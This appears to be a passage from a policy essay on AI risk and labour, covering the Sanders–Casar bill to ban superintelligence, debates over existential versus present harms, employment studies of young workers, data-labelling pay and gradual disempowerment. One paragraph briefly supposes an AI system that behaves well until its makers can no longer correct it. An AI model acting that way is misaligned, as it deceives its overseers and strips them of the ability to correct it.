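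Sanders began with data centres, one of the harms that Lennard says the doomsayers ignore. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop their construction until Congress had passed an AI safety law that protected working families, privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity. The draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's office, opens with a finding that leading experts have warned of "catastrophic consequences", so fear of disaster was the first reason given for a bill that would help people who live near planned data centres.

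The second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, was still "forthcoming" on 3 September, when Sanders and Casar announced it in Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. It has three main parts:

- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
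- a pause on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and safety rules;
- federal approval for advanced systems before anyone can deploy them.

The definition of superintelligence changed over time. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which today's best models arguably already do. The definition that Common Dreams reported on 23 September requires a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Both versions also cover any system that can disempower humanity, whatever its general intelligence.

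The House bill generally counts a system as advanced for the purposes of the pause if it was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The EU uses the same number to identify the most powerful models, and GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023. The new department would adjust the threshold every year. The Standard reports that people who recklessly break certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and that others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to modify dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet.

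Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI. The bill had support from both left-wing politicians who distrust the companies and some of the companies' own staff.

Even so, the two bills don't treat the two concerns equally. The ban deals mainly with catastrophe, and Casar stressed that it targets recursive self-improvement. A new department might use its powers against biased or deceptive software, but a system that sorts job applications needs far fewer than 10²⁵ operations, so the pause wouldn't cover it. A critic could also say that the sponsors should have spent their effort on a narrower bill that might pass. That might not have helped, since Congress had struggled to agree even on much less sweeping rules,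 according to the Los Angeles Times.

Neither bill has become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and the House version to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both were still in committee as of the latest reports this autumn. They will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

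Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and in an exit poll more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The poll question didn't separate concern about superintelligence from concern about electricity bills, and perhaps many voters don't either. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day. But her party hasn't decided whether to create a special committee on AI, partly because the chairs of existing committees don't want to lose control of the subject. Attention to superintelligence could displace attention to present harms in these committees, because their time is limited and someone will have to choose which bill to hear first.

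### Attempts to join the two concerns

Some writers think people don't have to choose between attending to superintelligence and attending to present harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. A large enough disaster deserves attention even if it is improbable, much as a homeowner insures against a fire she doesn't expect. This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore extinction altogether, but it doesn't settle how much attention each risk should get, which is what most of the critics are complaining about.

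A second approach treats present harms as causes of later disasters. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing systems can make other existential risks worse without becoming superintelligent. For example, software that fills the news with convincing lies could leave a country unable to agree on how to respond to a pandemic. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock.

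This gives people who care only about existential risk a reason to work on some present harms, but not all of them. When police arrest a man because of a mistaken face match, he suffers a serious wrong, but his arrest barely affects humanity's survival. If present harms mattered only as steps towards extinction, his case would get the lowest priority, which is what the critics fear.

The most practical proposal is to look for remedies that address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. For example, DAIR wants companies to document their models because the public should know whose data and labour went into them. The same documents would help an inspector check whether a model has dangerous abilities. Outside audits and reports of serious incidents would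 also serve both purposes.

Some present harms are also small examples of what worries people who expect far more capable AI systems. Truthout reports that in October 2026 the security company Wiz revealed it had used AI tools to find critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of the web. Attempted attacks surged, and four European governments took some of their websites offline, which harmed the people who needed them.

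One could go further and argue that the same measures are enough for both present harms and superintelligence, so nobody needs to study superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, and we already have good reasons to guard against those failings. They reply that we may have to study extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most, and that a disaster could also come from many researchers who each acted sensibly but didn't know what the others were doing. Another problem is that audits and incident reports work on faults that people can see, so they would do much less against a system that behaved well until its makers could no longer correct it.

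Even people who accept shared remedies will sometimes have to choose between the two concerns, most clearly over open models. Those who worry mainly about the power of a few companies have reason to want developers to publish their models, so that universities, small firms and poorer countries can use and examine them. But nobody can recall a published model or stop a criminal from removing its safeguards, so people who worry about catastrophe have reason to oppose publication.

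The Sanders–Casar bill contains a similar conflict, because a rule suited to preventing more capable systems could also hinder repairs to existing ones. As The Standard describes the House version, companies could not modify or fine-tune an advanced system during the pause. Suppose a company discovered during the pause that a chatbot already in use encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Unless the law made an exception, the company could withdraw the chatbot but not retrain it.

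The division into present and future harms also leaves some people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither side has an adequate picture of what AI may do in the global South, where misinformation campaigns had disrupted politics in countries such as Kenya before today's language models existed. It objects to wealthy countries deciding that extinction is the most important risk, though it doesn't dismiss that risk. A Kenyan official might reasonably want help with election misinformation first, which neither a ban on superintelligence nor an American deepfake law would provide.

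## Workers, jobs and the expectation of full automation

Wages, unions and working conditions hardly appear in early singularitarian writing. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky mentions jobs mainly as an excuse for holding technology back. He wrote that the enemies of progress would have suppressed the car "to protect jobs in the saddle industry". He wanted to end poverty and every other evil permanently, and expected the singularity to do it.

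Yudkowsky's one description of a workplace involves only believers. Alice has money, Bob has a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Yudkowsky says Carol isn't really an employee, because she is using Bob to pursue her own goal. That may be true of a programmer who believes in the project and could easily find another job, but few workers are in that position.

The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that machines might do to workers what tractors had done to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Economists who disagree about full automation largely disagree about whether people would be like the saddle makers, who could learn another trade, or like the horses, which could not.

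Kurzweil has mostly compared workers threatened by automation to saddle makers, pointing out that most of the jobs Americans did in 1900 have disappeared and that people found new ones. But in 2018 he also predicted that rich countries would have a universal basic income by the early 2030s, that people would live very well on it, and that their main worry would be finding meaning.

### Sharing the returns to capital

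Altman took the loss of wages more seriously. Altman's *Moore’s Law for Everything*, an essay of March 2021, predicts that power will shift from labour to capital and that most people will end up worse off unless governments respond. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies, paid in shares, and on privately held land, paid in cash. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the proceeds. (When the research centre GovAI had him discuss the plan with the tax economist Bill Gale, the host had to explain that "AGI" means "adjusted gross income" to tax specialists.)

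Altman assumed that American companies and land, then worth about $80 trillion, would double in value within ten years, and calculated that the tax would then pay each adult about $13,500 a year. That is roughly a quarter of what a typical full-time worker earned in 2021. If companies and land did not rise in value, the payment would be about half as large.

OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which Angelo (2026) describes as a plan to move the tax burden from labour to capital. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan suggests a tax on automated labour and a public wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would pay returns to citizens. OpenAI warned that the payroll taxes that fund Social Security could otherwise collapse. In June, a reply in Fortune (2026) objected that commentators want to rewrite the tax system before anyone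 knows what AI will do to the economy.

Critics instead object that such plans treat labour as a passing problem that future wealth will solve. Workers would lose their wages first and get the dividend later, if a legislature voted for it. Britain's industrial revolution shows that such a delay can last for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent. Altman's plan is meant to avoid this delay, but its weakness is that he expects workers to lose economic power and still win a large political fight against the owners of capital.

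The plan also covers only one way AI affects workers. Some people are badly paid to build AI systems, and others work under software that watches and grades them. These effects don't depend on full automation.

### The people who train AI systems

Chatbots depend on people who write, label and rank examples. Learning from human feedback alone needs thousands of such judgements.

In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had read and labelled descriptions of child abuse, torture and suicide to help OpenAI train a safety filter that would keep such material from ChatGPT's users. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, when the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was about $1.52. OpenAI contracted to pay their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, $12.50 an hour, which Sama said also had to cover managers, buildings and other costs.

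The psychological harm can be severe. A Kenyan psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in 144 former Facebook moderators who were suing Meta and Sama. Because the diagnoses cover only claimants, the figure is not an estimate of how common the disorder is among moderators in general.

Some data workers in rich countries are also poorly paid. In 2025 the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity published a survey of 160 American data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. They had about 29 hours of paid work a week, which comes to $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Unions helped recruit the participants, so they may have been unhappier than average.

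AI companies now also need experts. Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and other professionals to write and grade answers, said in 2025 that it paid them an average of about $85 an hour. These experts have more bargaining power than a labeller in Nairobi, though many are training models to do their own jobs.

### Software that manages people

A warehouse scanner can record how long a worker takes with each parcel, and a fairly simple program can rank workers by those times. In 2019 *The Verge* published a letter in which Amazon's lawyers said the company had dismissed about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and generated warnings and dismissals automatically, although the company said supervisors could override them.

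In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a survey of more than 6,000 managers about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79 per cent in four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan. Most thought the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter worried that it was unclear who was responsible when the software made a mistake. The OECD did not survey workers, who might have raised other concerns.

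None of this requires a machine more intelligent than a person. It affects people who keep their jobs, so employment figures don't show it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on job losses comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). They used payroll records from ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at the same set of American firms. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do, and compared employment between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026.

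Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and even in the most exposed group it rose by 4 per cent. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent from its 2022 level in the two most exposed groups, while it rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

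Employers mostly made this change by hiring fewer young people. They didn't dismiss more of them, and young workers left exposed jobs less often than before.

One finding points fairly specifically to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate occupations where users hand tasks over to the model from those where they work on tasks with it. A rise of one standard deviation in handing tasks over was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent in young workers' employment, while working with the model was associated with no such fall.

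Other findings make the case weaker:

- Exposed jobs usually require a degree. After adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 points to 9.
- Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and had been losing ground since 2020. Of a relative fall of about 30 points from the peak, some 13 only undid the boom.
- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the payroll data but about 2 in a large national survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

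The adjustment for education may remove part of AI's real effect, because language models are good at what colleges teach. So the figures of 18 and 9 points are better read as a range than as a mistake and its correction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused the gap.

Even if AI caused the entire 19 per cent shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed groups, the effect on total employment would be small. People of that age make up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed groups, so the shortfall is about 1 per cent of all jobs.

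### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for a shift away from hiring beginners that was caused by remote work. Experienced staff find it harder to supervise and teach a beginner they rarely meet, so employers with remote staff have reason to hire people who already know the job. Remote work is also common in the occupations most exposed to AI. Rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77.

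They tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires by 2025. When they put both into the same model, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

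The timing also supports their case. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, forklightning points out that the junior share of hires had already fallen about 5 points from its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. The economist Joshua Mask similarly found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent effect of exposure to AI (Temple University, 2026).

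Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they adjust for remote work, their estimate falls only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data and still found an effect of AI, so the disagreement seems to come from the different data sets. Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements, and nobody has yet explained why these produce a different result.

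Remote work, unlike AI, can explain a fall that began before ChatGPT. It explains less well why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the shift to remote work. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI, and their data end in 2025.

### Graduates, and other countries

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, when it should have risen if AI were shutting them out of work. The study covered people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Their unemployment rate is normally almost two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so Fairlie and Wu compared that summer with the previous four. They also found no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people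 without degrees. The result held when they added graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking.

This is more consistent with the payroll data than it seems. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café counts as employed, even though exposed occupations have one fewer young worker. Fairlie and Wu's survey is also much smaller than the payroll sample, so it could miss a modest effect.

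Evidence from elsewhere is just as mixed. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) summarises figures from Germany's ifo Institute and from Eurofound, an EU agency. Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026) presents a French study he co-wrote with four others. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports Canadian results.

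| Place | Measure | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Full-time workers aged 20–24, since 2022 | Down 14% | Not given |
| France | Permanent hires aged 21–29, since late 2022 | Down 28.3% | Down 7.5% |
| Canada | Hiring rate at ages 15–29, 2022 to 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |
| European Union | Share of newly hired young people entering jobs with high AI use, 2019 to 2025 | 27.7% to 30.3% | 72.3% to 69.7% |

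The French results in *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, fit the American payroll data well, even in showing fewer terminations as well as fewer hires. In Canada, hiring fell more in the jobs that AI threatens least, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were the cause. The EU figures average across 27 countries and cover a wider age range, so they could hide a fall in one country.

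### How many firms use AI

AI can affect hiring only where employers use it or expect to. The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of firms about this every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent reported using AI, according to Employ America, a research group that blames causes other than AI for graduates' job troubles. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026.

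Some of that growth comes from a change in the survey question. The survey used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that uses AI only to draft marketing emails could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The share of firms using AI also understates how many workers it reaches, because large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms use AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites a separate survey in which about 41 per cent of individuals used generative AI for work.

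The low figure for 2023 makes it unlikely that AI caused much of the early fall in junior hiring. AI is a more plausible cause of any changes since 2025. To attribute cuts in junior jobs to AI, a study would have to identify which firms adopted it and show that they cut those jobs because of it. None of the studies does both. The effect is hard to isolate because firms that adopt AI early differ from the rest in many other ways.

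### Whether the expectation hides or magnifies the effects

Expectations of job loss have far exceeded these figures. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Fairlie and Wu note that Altman has since said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) cites a survey in which 47 per cent of recent graduates said that AI had already affected hiring in their field.

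In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion. The survey may miss some losses, because people don't always know why they lost a job and can't report losing one that an employer never advertised, but the reported losses fall far short of mass replacement.

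Exaggerated expectations of automation can harm workers. A manager who thinks AI will do all junior work in two years has less reason to train a junior now. Employers can also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and Marc Andreessen, a supporter of AI, has called it a scapegoat for downsizing. Politicians on the workers' side also exaggerate the threat. In October 2025 Sanders's staff published an estimate, based on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks it could do, that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

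Data labelling and worker monitoring, by contrast, are easy to overlook for someone who expects AI to end work. Such a person has little reason to ask what the people training AI earn, or to connect the timing of warehouse workers with superintelligence. The experiments on crowding out measured concern about "immediate harms" as a group, so they can't show whether these two issues get less attention as a result. But neither issue appears in Altman's or OpenAI's plans for sharing the gains from AI. Under those plans the money would go to American citizens, so a labeller in Nairobi would receive nothing.

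### Partial and full automation

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, has made one of the lowest estimates of what AI will do. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average saving on those tasks. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and that using it would pay off for 23 per cent of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent. The average saving is 14.4 per cent, so the rise in productivity is

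0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or about 0.66 per cent over the whole decade.

His method is sound for small changes, but its inputs come from studies of early language models and computer vision. Models have improved greatly since then. If AI took over 20 per cent of tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 10 per cent.

Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe automation as pushing people out of some tasks while new tasks draw them into others. David Autor and colleagues found that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The new work may come slowly and in different places from the old. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which traces employment in existing and new American firms from 1978, argues that job losses appear before job creation.

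Economists who model full automation drop the assumption that people will always have tasks to move into. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60, and automation then leaves them with tasks that earn only a tenth of all income. Workers are better off if output grows to 2,000, because they get 200, but worse off if it grows only to 300, because they get 30. In both cases, some tasks still require people. Once machines can also do those tasks, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, however large output becomes.

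Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* argues that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Today, when people save and invest, they add to the stock of machines, which makes each machine a little less valuable and each worker more valuable, so the owners of capital can pull only so far ahead. If machines can keep adding value without workers, income from capital can outgrow wages indefinitely.

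Some economists argue that people would still have work even if machines were better at everything, because computing power is scarce and it would pay to use it where its advantage over people is greatest. Even if they are right, the work might not pay a living wage. Horses could still pull carts in 1950, but for most owners the work no longer covered the cost of feed. Unlike horses, people have some protection because other people may want a human nurse, priest or footballer.

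Employment figures so far can't settle the dispute. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have modelled a path to full automation in which wages rise for years, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and then collapse as machines take over the last of them. On that path, the labour market would look healthy until fairly late.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the loss of human labour's value could itself lead to existential catastrophe. In their view, people could lose control of the future even if every AI did what its owner told it to, whereas the usual argument for alignment depends on a system turning against its makers.

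They begin by observing that economies and governments serve people fairly well, although nothing about markets or states guarantees it. People can steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also look after people because they depend on their work and spending. Labour earns about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so a company or government would harm itself severely by ruining the population.

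AI would weaken people's economic and political influence. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't. As wages shrink, people have less power as customers, and a strike has no effect if nobody needs the workers. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Those companies can also use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to repair the economy through politics.

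Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income but direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming.

This is also the most serious criticism of Altman's plan. People would receive the dividend only as long as the government chose to pay it, and the plan would remove one of the main reasons governments need to keep people content. Oil states offer some evidence, since several pay generous benefits and allow very little democracy. Norway is an exception, but it was a well-established democracy long before it found oil. That suggests a country would do better to settle who owns and controls AI while its workers can still strike.

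*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment would give voters a strong reason to interrupt it, and they could still vote when wages began to fall. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between countries to discourage such interruptions, much as AI companies say they can't slow down alone. People might also keep control through ownership, since the income from machines would go to their owners. That would protect shareholders, but about four in ten American adults own no shares, even indirectly.

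One part of the theory can already be tested. Kulveit and colleagues predict that employers and students will stop investing in skills they expect AI to make worthless, even before AI can replace those skills. The fall in junior hiring fits this prediction, but remote work and a weak job market could also explain it. Continued low junior hiring at firms that had not adopted AI but said they expected to would be better evidence.

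### What unions and lawmakers have done

Unions have won their clearest victories where they could stop production. Hollywood writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and under their contract, studios can't treat AI output as a writer's work or make a writer use AI. Dockworkers on the American east coast ratified a contract in February 2025 that raises pay by about 62 per cent over six years and forbids fully automated equipment. The *Principles* mocked much the same kind of protection. The ban may make ports more expensive to run, but it also requires employers to negotiate with the people whose work they want to automate.

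Data workers have less power, because their clients can move a contract to another country. Even so, more than 150 moderators and labellers in Nairobi voted to form a union in May 2023. Phillips argues that the left should confront AI's dangers with both organised labour and state regulation. Regulation is probably the more important of the two for workers who are so easy to replace.

Lawmakers have concentrated on decisions made by software. A 2024 European Union directive requires a human to make the decision when a platform such as Uber suspends or dismisses a worker, and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put this into national law. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it would have required notices even for harmless tools, but in 2026 the state banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

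The rule's effect depends largely on the word "alone". A manager who approves a list of dismissals in a few seconds has technically made the decision, and a worker would have trouble proving otherwise. A rule about firing also does nothing for people who are never hired, and the payroll data show the change in hiring. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 addresses the problem more directly. It would require large companies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off because of AI and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill.
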